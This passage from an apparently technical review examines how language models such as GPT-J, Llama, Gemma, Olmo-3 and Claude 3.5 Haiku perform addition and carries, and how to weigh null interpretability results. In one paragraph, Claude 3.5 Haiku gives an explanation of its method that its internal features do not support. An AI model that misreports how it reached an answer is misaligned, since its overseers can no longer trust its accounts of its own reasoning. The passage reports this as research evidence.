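Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the stronger claim that pretrained models use the Clock algorithm. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. (GPT-J's 23 per cent in the study by Nikankin and colleagues was for numbers up to 300, without the short instruction that Kantamneni and Tegmark put before each sum.)

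A helix is a coil, like a spring. If numbers climb a coil that makes one turn every 10 steps, a number's height gives its size and its angle gives its last digit, so 46 lies directly above 36. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use a generalised helix with one height and four angles, for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

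The bracket holds nine values, and the matrix C, which is the same for every number, maps them into the residual stream. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in GPT-J's activations. The researchers also chose a period of 100, partly because we write numbers in base 10.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the activation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. Patching in the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Deleting the helix from the activation did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation.

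For GPT-J, they describe the calculation in four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the final position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, with help from a few attention heads.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27, and a few more heads, turn that helix into logits for the answer.

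Much of the evidence comes from sorting components by what they output and what their output affects. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. Of those 20, 11 mainly move the helices for a and b, and four handle a, b and the sum. The other five take the helix for the sum from earlier MLP layers and write it to the logits. Heads like these could explain why attention seemed to compute remainders in GPT-2-XL, since a head that passes on a finished sum also adds periodic scores.

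Kantamneni and Tegmark then studied individual neurons in GPT-J. When they kept 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of the total, and mean-ablated the rest, the model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts. They fitted a formula to the input of each neuron they had kept, using linear and cosine terms in a, b and a + b at the four periods. Replacing the actual inputs with the formulas' values preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

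### The missing step in the Clock account

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how GPT-J makes the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock network, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate that computation. This is a large gap because this step, the third of four, is the addition. The other three steps describe how the model represents numbers, moves them and reads them out.

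They also found the helix for a + b at the final position in all three models, and they call this compelling evidence that all three use the Clock. I think that goes too far, because different procedures can start and end with numbers on circles, as the Pizza network illustrates. If a model represents all numbers as helices, any method of adding, including a table of memorised digit sums, would produce its answer as a helix.

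The neuron formulas leave the same gap. Because they include a + b, they can describe a neuron that responds to the sum without explaining how the sum reached that neuron. The 75 per cent figure also needs comparing with the score of a rival description.

The account fits Llama3.1-8B less well. The helix for a number works in that model, but the helix for the sum has a weaker effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues found activation patterns in Llama3-8B unlike those in GPT-J. Part of the dispute may arise because the models add differently, since the best evidence for the Clock comes from GPT-J and the best evidence for heuristics comes from a Llama model.

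The helix also doesn't capture everything about numbers in GPT-J. It did better than the statistical summary on a − 23 and on telling odd from even, but worse on whole-number division by 5 (4.55 against 5.24), multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and solving x − a = 0 (4.56 against 4.77). The helix still had an effect on all of these tasks, so other structure probably exists alongside it.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

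Anthropic's researchers found a similar division between size and remainders in a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku through a replacement model, an approximate copy in which 30 million artificial units called features do the work of the MLP neurons. Many features have a recognisable meaning, and the researchers traced how they affect one another on a single prompt. (They say that such tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

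For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths:

- On the path for size, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
- On the path for the last digit, features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

Neither path alone determines the answer. There are ten whole numbers from 90 to 99, and nine two-digit numbers end in 5, but only 95 is in both groups. More generally, any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so a model with the right last digit needs only an estimate that narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers.

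The same arithmetic shows how the method should fail. If the size estimate is ten too low, in the eighties instead of the nineties, the last digit is still 5 and the answer becomes 85. If the estimate is ten too high, the answer becomes 105. Even a small change in the estimate can cause an error of ten, because the nearest number ending in 5 is 95 for an estimate of 92 but 85 for an estimate of 89.

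Such errors are common. Zhou and colleagues found that 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. But a column procedure that drops a carry would also turn 36 + 59 into 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested that explanation in GPT-J, where 46 per cent of the wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. If dropped carries caused the low answers, those sums should have needed a carry more often, but they did not. The more likely cause is the readout, because GPT-J's final scores rise and fall with a period of 10. The numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer therefore also score well, and a slight general bias towards smaller numbers gives the lower one a higher score.

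When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no such steps in the features they traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

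The path for the last digit has some features of a dedicated mechanism, although Lindsey and colleagues call both paths heuristics. If the model has a feature for each of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, that path is an exact procedure, even though it works from a table. It also works outside written sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does.

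The model can also use a sum without outputting it. In a line of code that multiplies (4 + 5) by 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote 9 by default, but in this context they also feed later features that lead to 27. A rule that only raised the scores of compatible answers would help little here, because 9 is not the answer.

### Waves and rules in the same neurons

Many of the labels that Nikankin and colleagues gave to neurons describe waves. "The answer is even" has a period of 2, and "the answer leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10" has a period of 10. A range such as 150 to 180 is not periodic over the numbers they tested, but a wave with a long period or a straight line can approximate it.

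Suppose a neuron's activation follows a cosine with a period of 10 that peaks at 1 when the sum ends in 5. The activation is 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and 0.31 for sums ending in 3 or 7. The rule-matching procedure would label this neuron "the answer ends in 5", someone fitting waves to its activation would find a near-perfect cosine, and neither description would be wrong.

For the other sums, a strict last-digit rule and the cosine make different predictions. The rule treats a sum ending in 4 like one ending in 0, while the cosine predicts a much stronger response to the 4. The steering experiments of Du and colleagues support the cosine, since they gave tentative evidence that digits are arranged in a circle. However, the four periods of the helix do not explain the multiplication neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to multiples of 13.

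A third description groups the neurons by digit column. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activations distinguish digit sums in a single column, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3. In models that read a three-digit number as one token, they found largely separate sets for the units, tens and hundreds. They then swapped the activations of one set at a time between two problems. For example, using the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 changed the model's answer to 347 + 231 from 578 to 573.

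In Llama3-8B, the swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama3-70B, the rates were only 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. These rates come from the best of seven thresholds for including neurons in each set, which probably inflates them a little. The sets are also large. In Llama3-8B, they together contained about 60 per cent of the neurons in a typical layer, whereas GPT-J completed most prompts with 1 per cent of its neurons.

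Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are fragments of these digit circuits. When they plotted the activations of the highest-ranked neurons, they found one in the units set that responds to even answers and one in the hundreds set that responds to answers from 900 to 999. They call this analysis preliminary, but it suggests that the rules are not a random assortment, since rules about the last digit tend to be in the units set and rules about large ranges in the hundreds set.

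The swaps aren't evidence for digit circuits over heuristics, though, because replacing all the neurons that respond to the units digits should also change the last digit of the answer in a bag of heuristics. In a more informative test, the researchers took the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, and put them into 347 + 231. The model favoured an answer of the form 572, without the carry, over 582. So the units set seems to contain the digit but not the carry, which the model must handle elsewhere.

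This result is also a small problem for the account based on size and last digit. If the size estimate is near 578, the nearest number ending in 2 is 582. The researchers report averages over 200 pairs of problems, and in many pairs the answer without the carry would be nearer. Sorting the pairs by this distance would show which account predicts the answers better.

### One shared sum or separate votes

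If waves, rules and digit circuits can all describe the same neurons, a more specific question is how the neurons' outputs combine. In 36 + 59, some neurons favour numbers near 92 and others favour numbers ending in 5. Each might add to the logits separately, so that 95 exists only as the answer with the highest total. Or their outputs might first form a representation of 95 that later layers use for whatever the task requires. Only the second arrangement has the kind of intermediate value that a dedicated mechanism requires.

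On an ordinary sum, it is hard to tell whether a model moves around a circle of values or adds the numbers directly, because the intermediate value is also the answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues avoid this problem in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) by asking questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle, so it could in principle move six places around it. They found that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

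Their evidence comes from swapping the result of one task into another. For each task, they trained a linear map to find the part of the residual stream that holds the result at the final position. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, these swaps worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was lower, but at least 40 per cent. If the result were stored as separate votes for the number 14, the model should have answered "14", but it did not do so on months or weekdays.

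The swap also works in reverse. Moving the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14 or, sometimes, 114. Across all such swaps, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different answers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. The researchers trained each map on only one task, not on these transfers between tasks, which partly answers the worry that a flexible map can find any algorithm in any network.

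The extra 100 is an informative error because 14 and 114 leave the same remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the periods that Feucht and colleagues could read reliably from the model's activations. If the swap transferred only waves with these periods, it could not distinguish 14 from 114. The researchers propose a compatible explanation, that the model never needs to represent the hundreds for these small sums.

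Some wrong answers about months also suggest that Llama adds first and then converts the total into a month. It often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", but when the researchers moved its intermediate result into an ordinary sum, it gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month, as when it does not turn 30 into June. A dedicated mechanism should produce this kind of error.

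Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in all four tasks to the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total. These neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum's remainder for one period. The shared sum is therefore a collection of remainders, and Nikankin and colleagues could reasonably label the neurons that compute them as heuristics. But it differs from a bag of heuristics because the remainders together form a value that later layers can convert into a number, a month or a weekday.

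The waves may be only part of how the network represents that value. To steer the answer by changing only the waves, the researchers had to make the new ones ten times as strong as the originals, and they acknowledge that other information in the network may counteract the change. The swaps also don't show how each group of neurons gets its remainder. Either the Clock's identities or a table of digit pairs like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku would produce the right value.

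### A whole number before its first digit

A shared value need not be periodic in every model. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time and can read sums from text or images. They trained linear maps to find 22 directions in its residual stream that control the answer. Swapping the 11 directions most closely aligned with waves recovered 23 per cent of the effect of swapping all 22. In Llama3.1-8B, the 11 most wave-like directions recovered 84 per cent. Waves are visible in both models, but in Gemma they poorly indicate which directions control the answer.

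The same study found that Gemma prepares more of the answer than the digit it is about to write. Nine of the 22 directions control the current digit, and the other 13 have little effect on it. The researchers combined the nine from one problem with the 13 from another whose answer started with the same digit, such as 52 and 57. The model wrote the shared first digit and then, in 77.6 per cent of cases, favoured the next digit of the second answer (7 in this example). Random replacements from other problems rarely had this effect.

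Juan and colleagues conclude that the model computes the full result early and keeps it until needed. But all their problems have answers below 100, so the full result is never more than one digit ahead of the digit being written. The data would fit equally well if the model computed only one digit ahead. That would also match what Baeumel and colleagues saw in an older model, Gemma 2 9B. Before that model wrote a three-digit answer, they found neurons for the hundreds digit and a smaller set for the tens, but none for the units.

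Number representations in Gemma are similar but not identical across inputs. When the researchers reused directions found for sums in text for the same operation in images, or the reverse, the directions had only about half of their effect, but 91 per cent after a rotation and a change of scale. This suggests a common format for numbers, but not necessarily a common procedure for adding them. The 13 directions have the same structure when the model repeats a number such as 43 without calculating anything. Such representations could hold the output of a Clock, a set of digit circuits or a bag of heuristics.

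The cross-task swaps in Llama are therefore better evidence of an algorithm than the helix or Gemma's shared format, because they show later layers using a sum as one step in a longer calculation. They make it hard to explain addition in that model by voting alone. They do not refute the finding that individual neurons follow partial rules, and they provide little evidence about harder problems, since the sums used numbers up to 100. Subtraction such as 226 − 68, which needs a borrow, might work differently, and Baeumel and colleagues excluded all problems that need a borrow from their three-digit subtraction tests.

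## Do language models compute carries?

Column addition requires carries, so they offer the most direct test of whether a language model uses that procedure. Its other intermediate values are less distinctive. A set of last-digit rules or a Clock with ten positions would also produce the 5 in 7 + 8 = 15. But a model that combines a size estimate with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for 36 + 59, does not have to compute a carry.

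Carries are also awkward for language models, because they move from right to left while the model writes its answer from left to right. Compare these two sums:

342 + 256 = 598

347 + 258 = 605

In both, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the tens digits to 9. In the first, the units add up to 8, so there is no carry and the answer starts with 5. In the second, the units add up to 15, so a 1 carries to the tens. That makes the tens 10, so another 1 carries to the hundreds and the answer starts with 6. A model that writes one digit at a time must produce this 5 or 6 first. A rule that uses only the next column's sum cannot distinguish the two cases, because that sum is 9 in both.

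Some small networks trained only on arithmetic solve this problem exactly. When a column sums to 9, they use the columns to its right to determine whether it produces a carry. It is less clear whether general language models do anything similar.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look exactly one column ahead when adding. The model adds no carry if the digits in the next column sum to 8 or less, adds one if they sum to 10 or more, and guesses if they sum to 9. The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which read and write numbers digit by digit, and on Llama-3-8B, which does not.

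The idea came from probes. Just before Mistral and Gemma wrote the hundreds digit of an answer, linear probes could read that digit well and the tens digit less well. For the units digit, the probes' accuracy stayed below 24 per cent at every layer. Baeumel and colleagues then wrote 100 problems for each way in which a carry can affect the first digit, and measured how often the models got that digit right:

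| Kind of problem | Example | Mistral | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% | 100% |

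Mistral and Gemma fail where the rule predicts, but they do better than guessing. A model that ignored the units would guess "carry" equally often on the last two kinds of problem. If it did so 30 per cent of the time, it would get about 30 per cent of one kind right and 70 per cent of the other. Whatever its bias, the two figures should add up to about 100. They add up to 148 for Mistral and 167 for Gemma, so some information about the units must affect the first digit.

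With random digits, the rule should get 95 per cent of first digits right. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4 per cent because they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. But 9 is the most common sum and comes up in 10 of every 100 pairs, so guessing in those cases gives the lower figure. They measured 94.6 per cent for Mistral, which is close to 95, and 97.1 per cent for Gemma, which is higher than the rule predicts.

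The rule does explain why models get worse as they add more numbers. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, and nine of the 37 possible column sums leave the carry uncertain. The researchers calculated that accuracy on the first digit should fall to 87.8 per cent. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemma reached 90.7 per cent and Mistral 81.4 per cent.

Llama handled the three-digit problems well because it writes the whole answer as one token. To test carries between tokens, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, whose answers take two tokens. The last digit of the first token was usually right when a carry came directly from the next column. Accuracy fell sharply when the carry started one column further right and had to pass through a 9. Llama can therefore handle such a carry within a token but often fails when it crosses between tokens. They did not test larger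 models or subtraction.

Baeumel and colleagues call their rule a heuristic, but it estimates a carry the same way for every problem, so by the definitions used here it is closer to a dedicated mechanism that stops too early. However, they inferred the rule from probes and errors and did not locate it inside a model, so something else could produce the same failures.

### What a readable carry shows

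Llama-3-8B gets three-digit sums right in a single step, so if it uses column addition, the carries should be somewhere in its activations. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used linear probes at the last position of the prompt to look for them in the Instruct version of the model. For each of the units, tens and hundreds columns, Yan built a set of problems, half of which produced a carry. The probes began to improve at around layer 14 of 32 and were nearly 100 per cent accurate on all three columns by layer 19.

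Probes could read the answer at about the same depth. Probes choosing among ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, improved sharply around layer 16 and were also nearly perfect from layer 19. When Yan converted the activations after each layer directly into scores for possible answers, the correct answer first ranked top between layers 23 and 31. Yan interprets this order of events as a sign of structured computation rather than recall, but notes that it does not show that the model follows the human procedure.

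The probe may be computing the carries itself, even though using a linear probe usually guards against this. It adds up weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold. If the activations contain the last digits of 347 and 258 as quantities, the probe can add 7 and 8 and check whether the total is at least 10. High accuracy could then mean only that information about both operands has reached the last position. If the model computed the carries first and used them to build the answer, we might also expect them to become fully readable before the answer does. Yan did not change any activations, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses the carries.

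### A carry that is not a whole number

A model might also estimate how close the columns to the right are to producing a carry, instead of deciding between 0 and 1. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, call this quantity the carry potential. At any column, it is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. At the hundreds column of 342 + 256, the potential is 9/10 + 8/100 = 0.98. For 347 + 258 it is 9/10 + 15/100 = 1.05. Rounding down gives the true carries, 0 and 1.

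Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds the estimate down. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, a potential of 1.05 gives an error 16 per cent of the time and one of 0.98 does so 34 per cent of the time. At 1.5 the risk is practically zero. The account therefore predicts errors near whole numbers and few between them. Since the wrong carry is nearly always one too high or too low, the digit should be off by one.

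To test this, Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes could not cause later ones. The off-by-one errors did cluster near whole numbers. The formula explained 80 per cent of the variation in their rate, with a fitted σ of about 0.05. At the fifth digit of the answer, which the researchers examined most closely, 657 of 705 errors were off by one. The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern with a slightly worse fit.

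These results are good evidence about when the model fails, but weaker evidence for a carry variable. The carry potential is the size of everything to the right of the current column, measured in units of that column, so a model that roughly estimated the answer's size would also fail near these boundaries. GPT-2-XL and Claude 3.5 Haiku both appear to make such estimates, and neither finding involved a carry.

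The sum 347 + 248 = 595 could help to distinguish rounding from the one-column rule. Its tens digits add up to 8, so the one-column rule is certain to give the right first digit. Its carry potential is 0.95, while that of 347 + 258 is 1.05. Both are 0.05 away from 1, so noisy rounding should cause about as many errors on one sum as on the other. If Baeumel and colleagues chose their digits at random, about 20 of the 100 problems in the second row of their table were like 347 + 248, and Mistral and Gemma got nearly all of that row right. This favours the one-column rule for those models, although nobody has reported a direct comparison of the two kinds of sum.

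Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry. They took sums in which the digits of one column add up to a number ending in 3, and found the average final-layer activation for a carry of 1, where the model writes 4, and for a carry of 2, where it writes 5. Shifting activations along the line between these averages changed the digit. Two answers near the boundary needed smaller shifts (0.1 and 0.3 in the study's units) than two far from it (about 0.5). However, the averages differ in both the carry and the digit the model is about to write. Any direction that favours 5 over 4 should have this effect, and answers near the boundary should always be easier to change.

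In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to read the carry potential. When the model's digit was inconsistent with both readings, they replaced it with the digit the readings implied. Accuracy per digit rose from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. The final activations therefore contain useful information that the model's output does not reflect, but their program, rather than the model, combined the two readings. The researchers acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that does the addition.

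### Errors in multiplication

Long multiplication also uses carries, so a noisy carry should cause errors there too. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this with five small open models on 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. On two-digit problems, the formula from addition fitted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates worse than a flat line. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the errors are harder to separate because multiplication sums several partial products. The carry potential also varies much more, reaching 17 in 99 × 99.

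Most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were not off by one either. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7 per cent had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even), compared with 44.4 per cent by chance. A carry that was off by one would change the digit's parity, so it cannot explain these errors. Off-by-one errors dominated only in the two highest columns, where they made up 64 and 85 per cent of errors.

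A model could correctly get whether the tens digit is even or odd without computing a carry, by using remainders. Take 47 × 38 = 1,786. On division by 4, 47 leaves 3 and 38 leaves 2, so their product leaves the same remainder as 3 × 2 = 6, which is 2. A number that ends in 6 and leaves 2 on division by 4 must have an even tens digit, as 1,786 does. This method needs only the last digit and the remainder on division by 4, and a model could represent both with waves. Bolton and colleagues also connect their finding to periodic representations, but they did not look inside the models.

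The pattern may be specific to a few models. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 69.5 per cent of tens-digit errors kept the right parity, and in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 67.9 per cent did. In Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, the share was at chance level. Those two models solved only 25.0 and 28.8 per cent of all the problems, so their errors may be closer to random guesses.

### Attempts to change a carry

Dalton made the most direct attempt to find a carry that a language model uses, comparing three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training. The first was trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The second was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The final version was then trained with reinforcement learning, using rewards for answers that a program can check.

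The models' accuracy fits poorly with column addition. They did best on problems in which a carry passes through every column, with 96.8 to 100 per cent correct, and worst on distractors that only look as if they contain a long chain, with 65.6 to 73.8 per cent. Long chains often have a recognisable form, as in 9,999 + 1 = 10,000, which was the only four-digit test problem that appeared word for word in the public post-training data. The models were also less accurate when they wrote the answer from right to left, although that order should suit column addition because each carry would be available before the digit that depends on it. On a separate set of problems, the final model scored 56.9 per cent in that order and 85.9 per cent in the usual order, while the SFT model scored 22.7 and 81.6 per cent. The unfamiliar format probably explains part of the drop.

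Probes could read carries from Olmo-3, but far less reliably than in Yan's study. At the end of the prompt, the probes identified the carry into a column with an average accuracy of 71.1 per cent in the SFT model and 73.8 per cent in the final model. Always choosing the more common answer would have given 57.3 per cent. Dalton trained each probe on fewer than 200 problems, which may have lowered its accuracy. The prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, so the model did not need to compute every carry at that point.

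Dalton then tried three ways of changing the carry, using pairs of test problems with opposite carries into one column. The pairs were chosen so that changing the carry would change exactly one digit of the answer.

- Pushing the activations along the direction that a probe had learned made no more difference than pushing them along random directions. Dalton tried this at two layers and three positions, on 73 problems that both models normally solved.
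- A learned swap used 1,024 pairs to find the part of the activation that best transferred the carry. The part it selected covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 7. On 64 new pairs, swapping it produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases in the SFT model and 12.5 per cent in the final model, or one and eight pairs.
- Direct patching copied the activations of the eight tokens before the column's calculation, at layer 27, from one problem to the other. It never produced the predicted answer on 64 pairs, and it made the predicted digit more likely than the original one in only 42.2 per cent of cases.

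The learned swap also changed at least one digit that it should have left alone in 37.5 per cent of cases in the SFT model and 9.7 per cent in the final model. The patching result may be due to this experiment's choice of layer. Layer 27 of 32 is late, so later tokens may already have picked up the carry from earlier layers.

An earlier swap in other models failed in a similar way. Replacing the neurons for the units digit changed that digit but did not transfer its carry. Probes can detect carry information in several pretrained models, but nobody has demonstrated a single variable in these models that sets the carry without changing the rest of the calculation. The best evidence that a transformer can use such a variable still comes from small networks trained only on arithmetic.

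### Carries in written reasoning

A model that writes out a column addition does not have to anticipate carries, because it starts with the units and reaches the leading digit last. After it writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1", the 1 is part of its input for every later step. Each step then needs only a short sum, which heuristics inside the network could handle, while the text records the steps completed so far. The whole process could therefore follow column addition even if no single pass through the network does.

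Writing out the steps raised the final Olmo-3 model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, from 86.9 to 93.1 per cent, on the 291 problems it finished both with and without them. This set excludes many hard problems, because the model often failed to finish its reasoning on six-digit sums. The SFT model gained 5.0 points and the DPO model lost 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The final model's gain did not differ significantly from the SFT model's, so it does not show that the last stage of training made written steps more useful.

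To test whether the written working affects the answer, Dalton had each model continue from working that another model had written. The SFT model solved 89 of 100 problems with its own working and 96 with the final model's. The final model solved 95 with its own working and 91 with the SFT model's. In ten cases, the SFT model's working led to a wrong answer even though both models could solve the problem without written steps. Given this faulty working, the SFT model repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final model seven times. The text clearly affects the answer, but the models may sometimes copy a result from it rather than calculate with its steps.

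Dalton tested the role of carries by preventing the models from attending to particular statements in working that the final model had written. Blocking a statement that used a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", did little more damage than blocking a random one. The previous statement usually contained the carry too, so the models could still find it there. Blocking both had a much larger effect:

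| Model | Nothing blocked | Random pair of statements blocked | Both carry statements blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final model | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

These accuracies are all multiples of 1/28, so they seem to come from only 28 problems. For the final model, the gap between the table's last two columns would then be seven answers. Blocking the carry statements also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so it did more than remove a single carry. Still, the results suggest that the models depend on the text where they work out and apply a carry.

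Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 only after it had answered 36 + 59, so the description could not have contributed to the answer. Written working that comes before the answer can contribute, and researchers can edit it directly. They could change "carry 1" to "carry 0" and check whether the next digit falls by exactly 1 while the others stay the same. This would swap the variable in the text, so they would not need to find where the network stores the carry.

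## When does failing to find a mechanism show that there is none?

A failed search is good evidence that a mechanism does not exist only if the search would probably have found the mechanism had it existed. The strength of the evidence also depends on what failed, because people use "null result" for three different findings.

In an empty search, researchers examine a model's components and find nothing that looks like the calculation, which leaves them with no explanation of the model's answers.

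An intervention fails when researchers change an intermediate value inside the model and the model does not give the answer that the proposed procedure predicts. Most of Dalton's carry swaps in Olmo-3 failed in this way. Such a failure shows that at least one of the researchers' assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

Nikankin and colleagues, by contrast, found heuristics that account for most of the model's behaviour, and matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. Only a finding like this is positive evidence for a rival explanation.

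The term "null result" is technically correct, because the search did not find a dedicated mechanism, but it is misleading. It leaves out the positive finding that heuristics produce most of the answers, and it makes the absence of an algorithm look as well supported as the presence of heuristics. It would be clearer to report the positive finding separately from the failure to find an algorithm.

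### How much a null result should change

In a hypothetical set of 200 models, 100 have a dedicated mechanism for subtraction. Two methods are used to look for it, and neither ever reports a mechanism that isn't there. The first detects 80 per cent of the real mechanisms, so it misses 20 and gives 120 null results. A model with a null result therefore still has a 17 per cent chance (20 in 120) of having the mechanism. The second method detects only 30 per cent, so it misses 70 and gives 170 null results. A null result from this method lowers the chance that a model has the mechanism only from 50 to 41 per cent (70 in 170).

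In general, if p is the chance of a mechanism before the search and d is the detection rate, the chance after a null result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance before the search | After a null, 30% detection | After a null, 80% detection | After a null, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 31% |

Two researchers who agree about an experiment can therefore still disagree about whether the model has the mechanism. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that a mechanism existed should still think it more likely than not after a null result from a method that detects 80 per cent of such mechanisms.

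Several weak searches can combine into a strong one. If five independent searches each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a mechanism that exists, all five will miss it only 17 per cent of the time. But searches that rely on the same assumption, such as that the model stores carries linearly, tend to miss the same mechanisms, so running four more after the first may add almost no evidence.

Finding heuristics is weaker evidence against a dedicated mechanism if researchers would often find them in models that have one. Suppose they would find convincing heuristics in 90 per cent of models that rely on heuristics, but also in 30 per cent of models that rely on a dedicated mechanism, because its parts can look like heuristics. If both kinds of model were equally likely at the start, the finding would leave a 25 per cent chance of a dedicated mechanism. If the 30 per cent were really 80 per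 cent, that chance would be 47 per cent. Researchers could estimate the rate for dedicated mechanisms by running the rule-matching procedure on networks known to use the Clock and counting how many neurons it labels as heuristics.

### Where the detection rate comes from

Researchers need positive controls, networks known to contain the mechanism, to estimate a method's detection rate, and a handful of them gives only a rough estimate. If a method finds the mechanism in 8 of 10 such networks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent. If a mechanism was as likely as not before the search, a null result could then leave anywhere from a 2 to a 36 per cent chance that one exists.

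Small networks trained only on arithmetic are the obvious controls, but a detection rate measured on them may not apply to a language model. Their components do little else, and their mechanisms are often strong and compact. They are also a biased sample, because we know they contain a mechanism only because somebody found it, usually with the same kinds of tool. Networks whose procedures nobody could identify, like many of those that Zhong and colleagues trained, can't serve as controls, so the measured rate is probably too high.

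This bias can matter a lot. Suppose a model has a 25 per cent chance of having a compact mechanism, a 25 per cent chance of having one spread over many components, and a 50 per cent chance of having none. The method finds compact mechanisms 90 per cent of the time and spread-out ones 10 per cent of the time. After a null result, the chance of a compact mechanism falls to 3 per cent, but the chance of a spread-out one rises to 30 per cent. A researcher whose controls all had compact mechanisms would assume a 90 per cent detection rate for both kinds, and would put the chance that the model has either kind at 9 per cent instead of 33 per cent.

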